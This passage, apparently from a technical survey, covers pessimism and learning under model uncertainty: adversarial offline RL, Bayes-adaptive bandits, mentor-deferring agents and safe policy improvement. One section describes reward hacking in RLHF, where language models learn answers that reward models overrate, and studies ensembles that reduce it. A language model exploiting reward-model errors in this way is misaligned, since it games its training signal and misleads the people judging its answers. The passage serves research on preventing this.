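2. It changes the policy to raise its value in the current model.
3. It changes the model to lower λJ(π, θ) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions).

The second term of the last expression keeps the model accurate on the data, and the first makes it pessimistic where the data don't constrain it. To estimate how to change the model, the program simulates transitions. It then makes those that turned out better than expected less likely and those that turned out worse more likely. Unlike the penalty method, which changes only the rewards, this method also changes the transitions.

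The table shows how λ controls caution. The data were twice as probable under θ1 as under θ2 and six times as probable as under θ3. Suppose an adversary picks the model that minimises J plus κ times the log of that model's ratio, where κ corresponds to 1/λ. Plan B's score is then the lowest of 8, 6 + 0.69κ and −5 + 1.79κ. The planner chooses C, the maximin plan, when κ is below about 3.9, B when κ is between about 3.9 and 21, and A, the MAP plan, when κ is larger.

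Rigter and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets for simulated walking and running robots and six for a robot that had to find its way through a maze. The total scores were:

| Method | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial model | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| Adversarial model, settings chosen without trials | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| Same method, no adversarial training | 694.4 | 45.8 |
| Reward penalty (Yu and colleagues) | 413.4 | 0.0 |
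| CQL, which uses no model of the environment | 767.4 | 303.6 |

The adversarial method scored twice as high as the reward penalty on walking and running, but adversarial training accounts for only about a third of the difference. On some datasets the program did best with λ = 0. The top row also uses the best of three settings for each dataset, chosen by running trials in the environment, which a truly offline program couldn't do. In the mazes, all the model-based methods did poorly, possibly because their policies were too aggressive and ran into walls.

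With high probability, the exact solution to the maximin problem is nearly as good as any policy whose states and actions the data cover, a guarantee similar to that of Jin and colleagues. The guarantee doesn't extend to the program's result, which only approximates that solution by alternating small changes to the policy and the model. The model it finds may be far from the worst in the set, so the policy's value under that model isn't a reliable lower bound.

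### Reward models trained on human preferences

Developers of language models face the same problem when the goal is uncertain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. At first the answers improve. With further training, the scores keep rising but people judge the answers to be worse, because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates. This is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

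Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether an ensemble helps. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among people. Coste and colleagues trained five much smaller reward models on these labels with different random seeds, and combined their scores Rᵢ in three ways:

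- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

They first used the combined score to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. The ensembles improved the final result, as scored by the large model, by up to about 30% over single reward models with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance did not.

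Coste and colleagues also used the scores to train a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and eliminated it when combined with a small penalty (a weight of 0.01) for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably worsened the result. The large reward model is only a substitute for people, so the experiment can't detect errors that it shares with the small ones.

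The lowest-score rule takes the minimum separately for each answer, so the minimum can come from different ensemble members. This makes it more pessimistic than using the single worst reward model for the whole policy, just as the per-step rule in inverse reward design was more pessimistic than the trajectory-wide one.

The zero point matters here too, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt reveal only differences in reward, so each ensemble member's rewards for a prompt can include a different constant. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes the lowest reward in an ensemble, but first subtracts each member's average reward on recorded answers to the same prompt that were left out of that member's training. This makes the typical recorded answer the reference point.

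*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer. One of its two derivations takes the worst case over distributions near the predicted one, measuring distance by relative entropy, as in the exponential rule. When the predicted distribution is normal, the exponential rule is exactly the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used, with λ = τ/2.

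### Errors that the members share

Disagreement can reveal an error only if the members make different errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Some ensembles had members that started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for the final training. Ensembles generalised better when their members also differed in the seed for pretraining, the first stage, in which a network learns from general text. Both kinds did better than a single reward model.

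Shared errors reduce the disagreement between ensemble members and make their average less accurate. Suppose each of five members has a normal error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The members' disagreement has a standard deviation of about σ√(1 − ρ), while the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/5).

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
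| Disagreement between members | 1.00σ | 0.32σ |
| Error of their average | 0.45σ | 0.96σ |
| Average gap between the mean and the lowest score | 1.16σ | 0.37σ |

Disagreement is more than twice the error of the average when the members' errors are independent, which is large enough to signal the error clearly, but it is only a third of the error when the correlation is 0.9. Adding members hardly helps, since even a hundred would leave an error of 0.95σ. A larger λ could compensate if the correlation were the same everywhere, but training steers the language model towards answers that all the members overrate, and disagreement is low on those answers.

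Evidence from language reward models fits this pattern. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of how the errors of such models vary together, describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which answers people should compare next. This worked no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error, which they thought was partly because all the members came from the same language model.

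*RewardUQ* (2026) reports that ensembles were still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty in early 2026. It also lists alternatives, including a normal approximation to the posterior over a single model's weights and models that predict a variance along with each reward. A predicted variance captures noise in people's judgements, so it may be low for an unfamiliar kind of answer that the model misjudges.

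The need to save memory and computation pushes developers towards ensemble members that are more alike. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes ensembles for the extra memory and computation they require, and pretraining each member separately takes far more computation than repeating only the final training. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes less demanding designs. In one, the members share almost the whole network and differ only in a last layer that turns the network's output into a score. In another, each member also has its own small set of adjustments to the shared network. The second design was more effective against reward hacking in a comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, as one would expect if members that share less of the network also share fewer errors.

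## Plans that can learn, and what conservatism costs

A policy trained with a penalty on unfamiliar actions avoids them for as long as it is in use, even if a few trials would show they are better. A policy that can learn from its own results can instead try an unfamiliar action and go back to the familiar one if the results are poor.

In the table of three plans and three models, suppose the planner could run a test that reveals the true model before it commits to a plan. If the test didn't reduce any of the values, the planner would average 7.9, compared with 6.1 for plan B, and its lowest value would be 1, the same as plan C's. If the test reduced every value by 0.5, the average would still be 7.4, but the lowest value would fall to 0.5, so a maximin planner would refuse the test and choose C.

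### Bayes-adaptive planning

Bayes-adaptive planning makes the planner's knowledge part of the state. In an ordinary MDP, the policy chooses an action from the current state s. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, it chooses from the pair (s, h), where h is the history of everything the planner has done and observed. The history determines the posterior, so the probability of moving to state s′ after action a is an average over models:

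P(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ p(θ | h) P(s′ | s, a, θ).

At the first step, this is the same as planning with the average model. But each observation changes h, which changes the posterior and all later probabilities. The planner can work out in advance how each possible result would change its beliefs, so it values an action partly for what it would learn from the result. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward in this MDP.

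The objective is still the posterior average E[J(π, θ)], but the policies can now test a hypothesis and change their later actions based on the result. Ni and colleagues describe the same problem as an MDP in which part of the state, the true model, is hidden and stays fixed throughout each episode.

Exact solutions are possible only for small problems, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

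### A bandit with one unknown arm

A bandit is a problem with a single state and several actions, called arms. Suppose the planner has 100 steps and two arms. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability p. Under the planner's prior, every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

After k successes and m failures with arm 1, the posterior mean of p is q = (k + 1)/(k + m + 2). If Vₙ(k, m) is the value of the best policy with n steps left, then

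Vₙ(k, m) = max{ 0.5 + Vₙ₋₁(k, m), q[1 + Vₙ₋₁(k + 1, m)] + (1 − q)Vₙ₋₁(k, m + 1) }.

The first option is arm 0, which teaches the planner nothing new. The second is arm 1, which changes one of the counts.

With two steps left and no trials so far, using arm 0 twice has an expected reward of 1. Trying arm 1 first also earns 0.5 on average at that step. If arm 1 gives a reward, its estimated rate rises to 2/3 and the planner uses it again. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the planner switches to arm 0. The total expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.08.

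The advantage is much larger over 100 steps. Consider a simple policy that tries arm 1 ten times and then keeps the better-looking arm. Under the uniform prior, every number of successes from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and k successes give an estimate of (k + 1)/12. The average total is

10 × 0.5 + 90 × (1/11) Σ max(0.5, (k + 1)/12) ≈ 5 + 90 × 0.614 ≈ 60.2.

| Policy | Average | If arm 1 never pays | If arm 1 always pays |
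|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always arm 1 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Ten trials, then the better-looking arm | 60.2 | 45 | 100 |
| Knowing p in advance | 62.5 | 50 | 100 |

Even a single trial, followed by 99 steps with whichever arm then looks better, averages about 58.3. The Bayes-optimal policy can change arms after every trial, so it does at least as well as the ten-trial policy, but it can't average more than 62.5.

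A maximin planner that considers every p uses arm 0 for all 100 steps, even though it is free to learn, because each trial of arm 1 would lose 0.5 in the worst case, where arm 1 never yields a reward. The planner gives up 10.2 on average to avoid a possible loss of 5. A CVaR planner is nearly as cautious. Given a choice between always using arm 0 and making ten trials of arm 1, it chooses the trials only if the tail covers more than about 70% of the posterior. A minimax-regret planner chooses the trials because their largest regret is 5, compared with 50 for always using arm 0.

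The experiment in which Ni and colleagues recorded only one of two actions was a version of this bandit, with arm 1 unrecorded. With a large enough penalty on the ensemble's disagreement, the policy always chose arm 0. Without a penalty, the policy briefly explored arm 1 and then settled on one arm. The unpenalised policy earned slightly less than the penalised one when arm 1 was worse and much more when arm 1 was better.

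In this bandit, trials lose no reward on average because arm 1's expected rate equals arm 0's. If arm 0 gave a reward with probability 0.6 instead, the ten trials would yield 1 less on average than ten uses of arm 0. Over 100 steps, the ten-trial policy would still average 65.3, compared with 60 for always using arm 0. It would do better only if there were at least 25 steps.

### Offline learning without a penalty

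Ni and colleagues applied the same principle to simulated robots. Their program, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 networks on a fixed dataset and maximises the average return across them, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policy is a neural network with a memory of the whole episode. To train it, the program repeats these steps:

1. It picks one network at random and keeps it for a whole simulated run, so that the policy faces one consistent model.
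2. It starts from a random point in a recorded run and gives the policy the history up to that point.
3. It simulates the policy's actions until the episode ends or the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
4. It trains the policy, and an estimate of future value, on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.

Without a penalty, the program needs another way to limit overestimated values. Most earlier methods simulate only a few steps and then add an estimate Q of the value of everything that follows. With H simulated steps, the training target is

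r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q.

If Q is too high by ε, the target is too high by γ^H ε. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after five steps but only 13% after 200. NEUBAY therefore uses long runs, commonly of 64 to 512 steps. Prediction errors also build up over long runs, so the program stops a run when the networks disagree too much.

The cut-off was critical. On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, a standard set of tests with walking and running robots, the average score was 80.1 when the cut-off was the largest disagreement in the dataset. Lowering the cut-off to the 90th percentile made the runs shorter and reduced the average to 22.5, because the program badly overestimated values. Using five networks instead of 100 reduced the average to 65.9.

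Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published methods on 33 datasets. The table shows average scores, and higher is better. The published methods in the last column are all conservative and learn a model of the environment.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
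| AntMaze (finding a way through a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best mean score on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. On average, it was close to the best conservative method on D4RL locomotion but far behind in the mazes. Ni and colleagues attribute the maze results to narrow data, hard-to-model movements with many contacts, and rewards too rare to guide exploration.

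They also grouped the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how widely it covered the possible states and actions. NEUBAY was among the best methods on:

- 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour;
- 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage;
- 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage.

The results on low-quality data are consistent with the bandit example, where the data showed only a mediocre arm. Narrow coverage is harder for NEUBAY because the ensemble has to represent the plausible models well where it has almost no data. If every network is wrong there in the same way, training in those networks can't teach the policy to handle the true environment.

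A further test suggests that learning during use explains only part of NEUBAY's performance. When the policy saw only the current state and had no memory of the episode, its average fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion but rose slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8. In the mazes where NEUBAY had any success, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. A policy may need memory in mazes for reasons other than identifying the model, so this drop doesn't directly measure the value of adaptation.

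### The measured effect of a penalty

Differences between whole methods don't isolate the cost of conservatism, because the methods also differ in their networks and training. Ni and colleagues therefore added a penalty to NEUBAY and kept the rest of the method unchanged. The penalty was λ times the networks' disagreement, divided by the average disagreement on the dataset. The average scores were:

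| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, three datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, four datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The last two rows leave out the datasets on which NEUBAY scored zero. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty made almost no difference, while the largest lowered the score by 22.7 points. In the mazes, every penalty hurt performance.

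These averages include some large improvements on individual datasets. With a suitable penalty, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on recordings of a moderately skilled hopping robot and from 24.5 to 48.2 on recordings of the same robot moving at random. On human demonstrations of a hand handling a pen, it rose from 20.8 to 35.9. Each of these datasets needed a different λ. If the program had used the best penalty on the two hopper datasets and none on the others, its D4RL locomotion average would have been about 86.4, higher than any rival's.

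An offline program can't run the trials needed to find those values of λ, and the main results also relied on such trials. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues tuned a learning rate and the share of recorded data in training by measuring the final policy's performance in the true environment. This is common in offline benchmarks, including for the methods in the comparison, but it makes the scores overstate what a truly offline program would achieve. The penalty test also reused the settings that worked best at λ = 0, which favored the version without a penalty.

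The evidence therefore doesn't support always using a penalty or never using one. Heavy penalties clearly reduced scores on most low-quality datasets (six of the eight that Ni and colleagues examined), but had little effect on datasets that mixed medium and expert behaviour, because those already contained good actions for the policy to use.

### Caution in a plan that learns

A planner can also learn while being cautious. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, keep the history in the state but maximise the CVaR of the total reward instead of its average. Because CVaR applies to the total from a single run, it guards against bad luck as well as a bad model.

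Rigter and colleagues express this rule as a game against an adversary that may raise the probability of bad models and of bad outcomes within each model, but may not multiply the probability of any complete history by more than 1/α. For the worst 20% (α = 0.2), the limit is a factor of five. If the adversary doubles the probability of a bad model, it can multiply the probability of any sequence of outcomes within that model by at most 2.5.

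The program chooses an action using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and concentrates on the most promising ones. The adversary can choose from a continuous range of probabilities, so the program tries a few of them and uses the results to decide which to try next.

In one test, a betting game, the planner starts with 10 units of money and can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each of six rounds. The probability of winning is unknown, but the planner's prior, Beta(10/11, 1/11), has a mean of 91%. A single loss lowers that estimate to 45%, so one result can change the plan.

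In the other test, a car had to choose between four types of road with unknown travel times. It earned 80 for reaching its destination, minus the time taken. The table gives averages over 2,000 episodes, with the true model drawn from the prior for each episode.

| Task and objective | Average over worst 3% | Average over worst 20% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, average | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
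| Betting, worst 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| Betting, worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving, average | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Driving, worst 20% | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Driving, worst 3% | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

In the driving task, optimising the worst 20% raised the average over that tail by 6.3 and lowered the overall average by 11.9. In the betting game, the planner that focused on the worst 3% finished with almost exactly the money it started with, so it had hardly bet at all and had missed nearly all the benefit of a game that was probably in its favour.

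Applying CVaR to the average model worked much less well. In the betting game, a planner that treats the chance of winning as a known 91% puts the probability of losing two bets in a row at 0.8%. Under the full prior, it is 5.0%, because losing the first bet makes a second loss more likely. Two losing bets of 5 use up all the money. That outcome makes up only about a quarter of the worst 3% under the average model, but all of it under the full prior. The planner therefore underestimated this risk, and its actual average over the worst 3% was 0.

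Rigter and colleagues tested only small problems. Their program recomputes the posterior throughout the search, which rules out complicated priors. It computed for about 205 seconds per driving episode when it optimised the worst 20%, compared with 74 for the method that optimised the average. They also drew the true model from the prior, so the planner's prior was correct.

### Learning against an adversary

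In the bandit, a planner could afford a few failed trials because later gains made up for them. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a control problem in which one bad step can't be offset. The state x starts at 0 and follows

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where u is the control and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The constant a lies between −Δ and Δ, but the controller doesn't know its value. An adversary chooses a and the disturbances, and the controller tries to keep the largest size that x ever reaches, its peak, as small as possible.

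Ho proves that the lowest peak a controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. The best controller tracks the interval of values of a consistent with the data, and at each step acts as if a were the midpoint of that interval.

Suppose Δ = 5. The adversary first pushes the state from 0 to 1. This reveals nothing about a, because a was multiplied by 0. The interval for a is still [−5, 5], so the controller assumes a = 0 and applies no control. If a = 5 and the next disturbance is 1, the state jumps to 6. Only a = 5 could produce such a large jump, so the controller can now identify a exactly and keep the state between −1 and 1 from then on.

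No controller can avoid this jump. When the state first reaches size 1, every value of a is still possible, and any control that helps if a = 5 makes things worse if a = −5. The midpoint is a hedge because it minimises the largest possible error.

The results for other approaches at Δ = 5 are:

| Approach | Worst-case peak |
|---|---|
| Assume the midpoint | 6 |
| Assume the value of a that needs the least control | At least 9 |
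| Start with a test input of size 1, then assume the midpoint | 11 |
| Explore, then fix one estimate permanently | At least 11 |
| Always assume one end of the interval | At least 19 |

Optimism means acting as if the most favourable plausible model were true. This gives no guidance here, because a controller given the true value of a could achieve the same peak whatever that value was. The designer has to add a preference between models, such as for the one that needs the least control. With that preference, the optimistic controller first uses a = 0, as the midpoint controller does. But if the adversary chooses a = −5 and moves the state from −1 to 4, the remaining interval is [−5, −3]. The optimistic controller then uses −3, and the next state can reach −9. The midpoint controller uses −4, and the next state can go no lower than −5.

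Posterior sampling, which draws a model at random from the posterior and acts on it, also falls short. If the controller draws a = 2 when the state is 1, but the true value is −5, the state can reach −8. A sampler centred on the midpoint can match the optimal peak on average at this step, but its peak will sometimes be higher.

Running a fixed number of trials and then making a permanent choice did well in the bandit but does badly here. When Δ is at least 1, the worst-case peak of this approach is at least 1 + 2Δ. If the controller's test inputs at a zero state never exceed the size of the disturbance, the adversary can cancel each one, and the controller learns nothing. It then commits to an arbitrary estimate, and the peak can be infinite.

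The midpoint controller still has to learn, because when Δ is at least 1, no fixed linear rule can keep the state bounded for every possible a. But it learns only from data that arrive anyway, without adding test inputs.

This passive learning can also leave small errors uncorrected. Suppose Δ = 5, a = 1, and a single disturbance moves the state to 1/6, with no disturbances afterwards. The data are then consistent with every a from −5 to 5, so the controller keeps using the estimate a = 0 and applies no control. The state stays at 1/6 forever, although a controller given the true a would return it to 0 in one step. The peak deviation is only 1/6, but the total deviation grows without limit.

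Ho limits the claim to peak cost in one dimension, with a fully observed state and free, unlimited control. When costs add up over time, the best policy can include exploration, even against an adversary.

### When caution pays

Caution gives up little reward when the data already contain good behaviour. If arm 0 in the bandit paid with probability 0.95, always using it would earn 95 on average. Knowing arm 1's rate in advance would raise the average to only about 95.1, so learning could add little. When arm 0 pays with probability 0.5, the same knowledge raises the average by 12.5.

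Caution is also more attractive when the planner can't adapt. If it had to choose one arm for all 100 steps, both would average 50, but arm 1's expected total could be anywhere from 0 to 100. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a minority. The thesis suggests that a milder treatment may be preferable even if most patients do slightly worse, or that patients could choose for themselves. A doctor who treats many patients may learn which treatment is better on average, but this doesn't undo the harm to those already treated.

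The case for caution is strongest when a loss is irreversible. Suppose the first failure of arm 1 ends the run. Trying arm 1 once and then returning to arm 0 would be worth 0.5 × (1 + 49.5), or about 25, so even a planner that maximises the average would stay with arm 0. If the planner assigned only a 1% chance to a failure ending the run, the ten-trial policy would still average at least 59.6. An averaging planner would therefore take the risk, although an unlucky first trial could leave it with nothing. Refusing the risk requires a more cautious rule, which in this example gives up at least 9.6 on average.

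## Handing over to a trusted policy

In the bandit with one unknown arm, the maximin planner never tries arm 1, so it never collects the data that could show that arm is better. The maximin rule also can't rank plans that do equally badly under the worst model in the set, and such ties become more likely as the set grows.

A fallback policy helps with both problems. This is a policy people already trust from experience, such as a human expert's decisions or a company's current policy. The planner can hand over to it when the worst case rules out every other option, and learn from the results.

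### An agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter give their pessimistic agent a mentor, either a person or a known-safe policy. When the agent defers, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent's models are more general than MDPs, because the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent scales its discounted totals so that values also fall in that range.

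The agent keeps one posterior over models of the world and another over models of the mentor, which are hypotheses about how the mentor picks actions. It updates the second posterior only when the mentor acts. At each step, the agent:

1. rebuilds its set of world models, adding the most probable first until their total probability exceeds β;
2. finds the policy with the highest minimum value over this set, and calls that minimum Y;
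3. draws one world model and one mentor model at random from the two posteriors, and computes X, the value of following that mentor model in that world;
4. draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2;
5. defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z or if Y = 0, and otherwise takes the next action of its maximin policy.

For example, if Y is 0.5 and X is 0.8, the agent defers when Z is below 0.3, which happens with probability 15%. If Y later rises to 0.78, the probability falls to 1%. Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent keeps some chance of asking whenever the mentor might plausibly do better.

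The condition Y = 0 covers the case where every policy might earn nothing. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some positive number, so this condition makes the agent ask for help only finitely many times.

In the bandit, the mentor's choices replace the agent's own trials. The agent sees how often arm 1 gives a reward if the mentor uses it, but otherwise may never find out.

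### What the agent guarantees

Let θ* be the true model, πᵝ the agent's maximin policy and πᵐ the mentor's policy. Write Jₜ(π, θ*) for the value of π from the situation at step t, and qₜ for the probability that the agent defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1,

lim inf [ Jₜ(πᵝ, θ*) − Jₜ(πᵐ, θ*) ] ≥ 0 and qₜ → 0 as t → ∞.

In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the agent almost stops asking the mentor for help. But both values are measured from the situation the agent has reached. The result therefore holds even if the agent has already done irreparable damage, because the mentor couldn't do much better from there either.

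A separate theorem covers such damage. Let E be an event that has never happened, and let θ_E be a model that matches the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If p(θ_E) is its prior probability, then

Pr(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ = (1 − β)/p(θ_E).

The mentor may still cause E. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, because the agent's set of models already includes θ_E. The proof has five steps:

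1. Until E happens, θ_E and θ* make the same predictions, so each observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed.
2. The posterior probability of the truth rarely falls far below its prior. The chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c, because its inverse never rises on average. If a share price behaved like that inverse, nobody could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for its price to multiply by c.
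3. The probability of θ_E therefore stays above 1 − β, except with probability at most δ.
4. The models outside the agent's set have a total probability below 1 − β, so θ_E must be inside it.
5. A policy whose next action causes E is worth 0 under θ_E, so its minimum is 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive minimum, and if there is none, it defers.

The required β can be very close to 1. With p(θ_E) = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, β must be 0.99995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raised the probability of θ_E to 0.1, β could be 0.995.

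The theorem also applies to good events. A first successful treatment for a disease is as unprecedented as a first disaster, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause either before the mentor does.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would use most of the patterns it is 99% sure of from its data, and that people often miss such patterns.

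The coin example also shows a limit of the safety theorem. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. The two theorems imply that for β close to 1, the choice that triggers E will probably be one of the mentor's coin flips. The guarantee covers only the last action before E, so the agent can create a situation in which a routine action by the mentor triggers E.

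### What the guarantees assume

The true world model and the true mentor model must both have positive prior probability. The class of models must also contain θ_E for every event of concern. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within some limit on time and memory. The theorem then covers events that a program can detect within a related limit.

The mentor must be competent, because the agent is only guaranteed to match the mentor's performance and nothing prevents the mentor from causing the disaster. The mentor may also have to take over in situations it would never have entered on its own. Cohen and Hutter trust the mentor to choose safe actions but not to watch the agent and step in, since a person who would never accidentally cause a complicated failure might not recognise one in progress.

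The agent also needs unlimited computation for any rich class of models. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) studies agents whose world model comes from a learned predictor instead. It derives margins of error within which the agent's decisions to defer stay the same, but a counterexample shows that preserving those decisions doesn't ensure that the agent avoids a given event.

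Finally, the performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how often the agent will ask in its first thousand steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a problem in which each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product. Even a 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The paper proves that, in general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the proposed algorithm's regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

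*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test for when to ask. The agent acts alone in states close to those where it has already asked a relevant question, and asks a mentor for help everywhere else. It is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

### Improving on the policy in use

Often there is no mentor to ask, only a dataset and the policy that produced it, called the baseline. Safe policy improvement looks for a new policy that is very likely to do at least as well as the baseline. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, solve

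maximise over π: min over θ in Θ of [ J(π, θ) − J(π_B, θ) ],

where π_B is the baseline. The baseline scores 0 under every model, so the best score is never negative, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline if the true model is in Θ. Subtracting a plan's values favours that plan, as the earlier comparison of zero points showed, but here the planner wants this effect.

A common alternative compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues show how this can fail in a two-state problem. The first state is well understood, and the baseline takes a slightly inferior action there. The second state is uncertain, but it affects both policies in the same way.

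| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The common test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, but subtracting the baseline under each model separately shows that the new policy gains 1 under every model.

This subtraction makes the problem NP-hard, even with rectangular sets, because the same transition probabilities have to lower the new policy's value and raise the baseline's. Petrik and colleagues therefore assume that the transition probabilities of the baseline's actions are known exactly, which turns the problem into an ordinary robust MDP. The approximation is reasonable if the baseline produced the data and its actions are well recorded.

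The experiments used two problems: a simulated website whose customers move between states, and buying and selling energy with a battery. On the website problem, planning with the fitted model could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The approximate method reliably improved on the baseline and clearly beat the other methods at small sample sizes. It also did best in most of the battery tests, although those results were averaged over only five runs.

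### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a simpler method called SPIBB. The planner sets a threshold N and counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the new policy takes it in that state with the same probability as the baseline policy. The planner gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times.

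Suppose the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain 60, 25 and 3 examples of them. With N = 10, the third action keeps its probability of 0.2, and the better of the first two gets the remaining 0.8. Three lucky results can't lead the planner to raise the third action's probability, but the planner can't lower it either. A variant lets the planner lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. The variant has no formal guarantee, but it did better in most of the tests.

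For the main method, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

(4V/(1 − γ)) √( (2/N) ln( 2SA × 2^S / δ ) ) − (improvement in the fitted model),

where V is the largest possible return and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee is weak at practical thresholds. In their 25-state grid, with four actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128 at N = 20, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each action that the planner wants to change. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the amount of data needed for such guarantees as substantial.

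The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments. In the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and compared both the average result and the average over the worst 1% of runs:

- Planning with the fitted model improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and the planner exploited the resulting errors.
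- The robust MDP did even worse. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful, and ignored the goal.
- A reward penalty for rarely recorded actions worked well on average at a weight of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like the fitted model, and at 0.004 like the robust MDP. Even at the best weight, some runs on small datasets were catastrophic.
- SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight failures with a low threshold and only ten recorded trajectories.

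The robust MDP failed here because it had no baseline policy to fall back on. Its policy reduced the risk of model error by going to the states where the model was least uncertain, but this didn't help it reach the goal.

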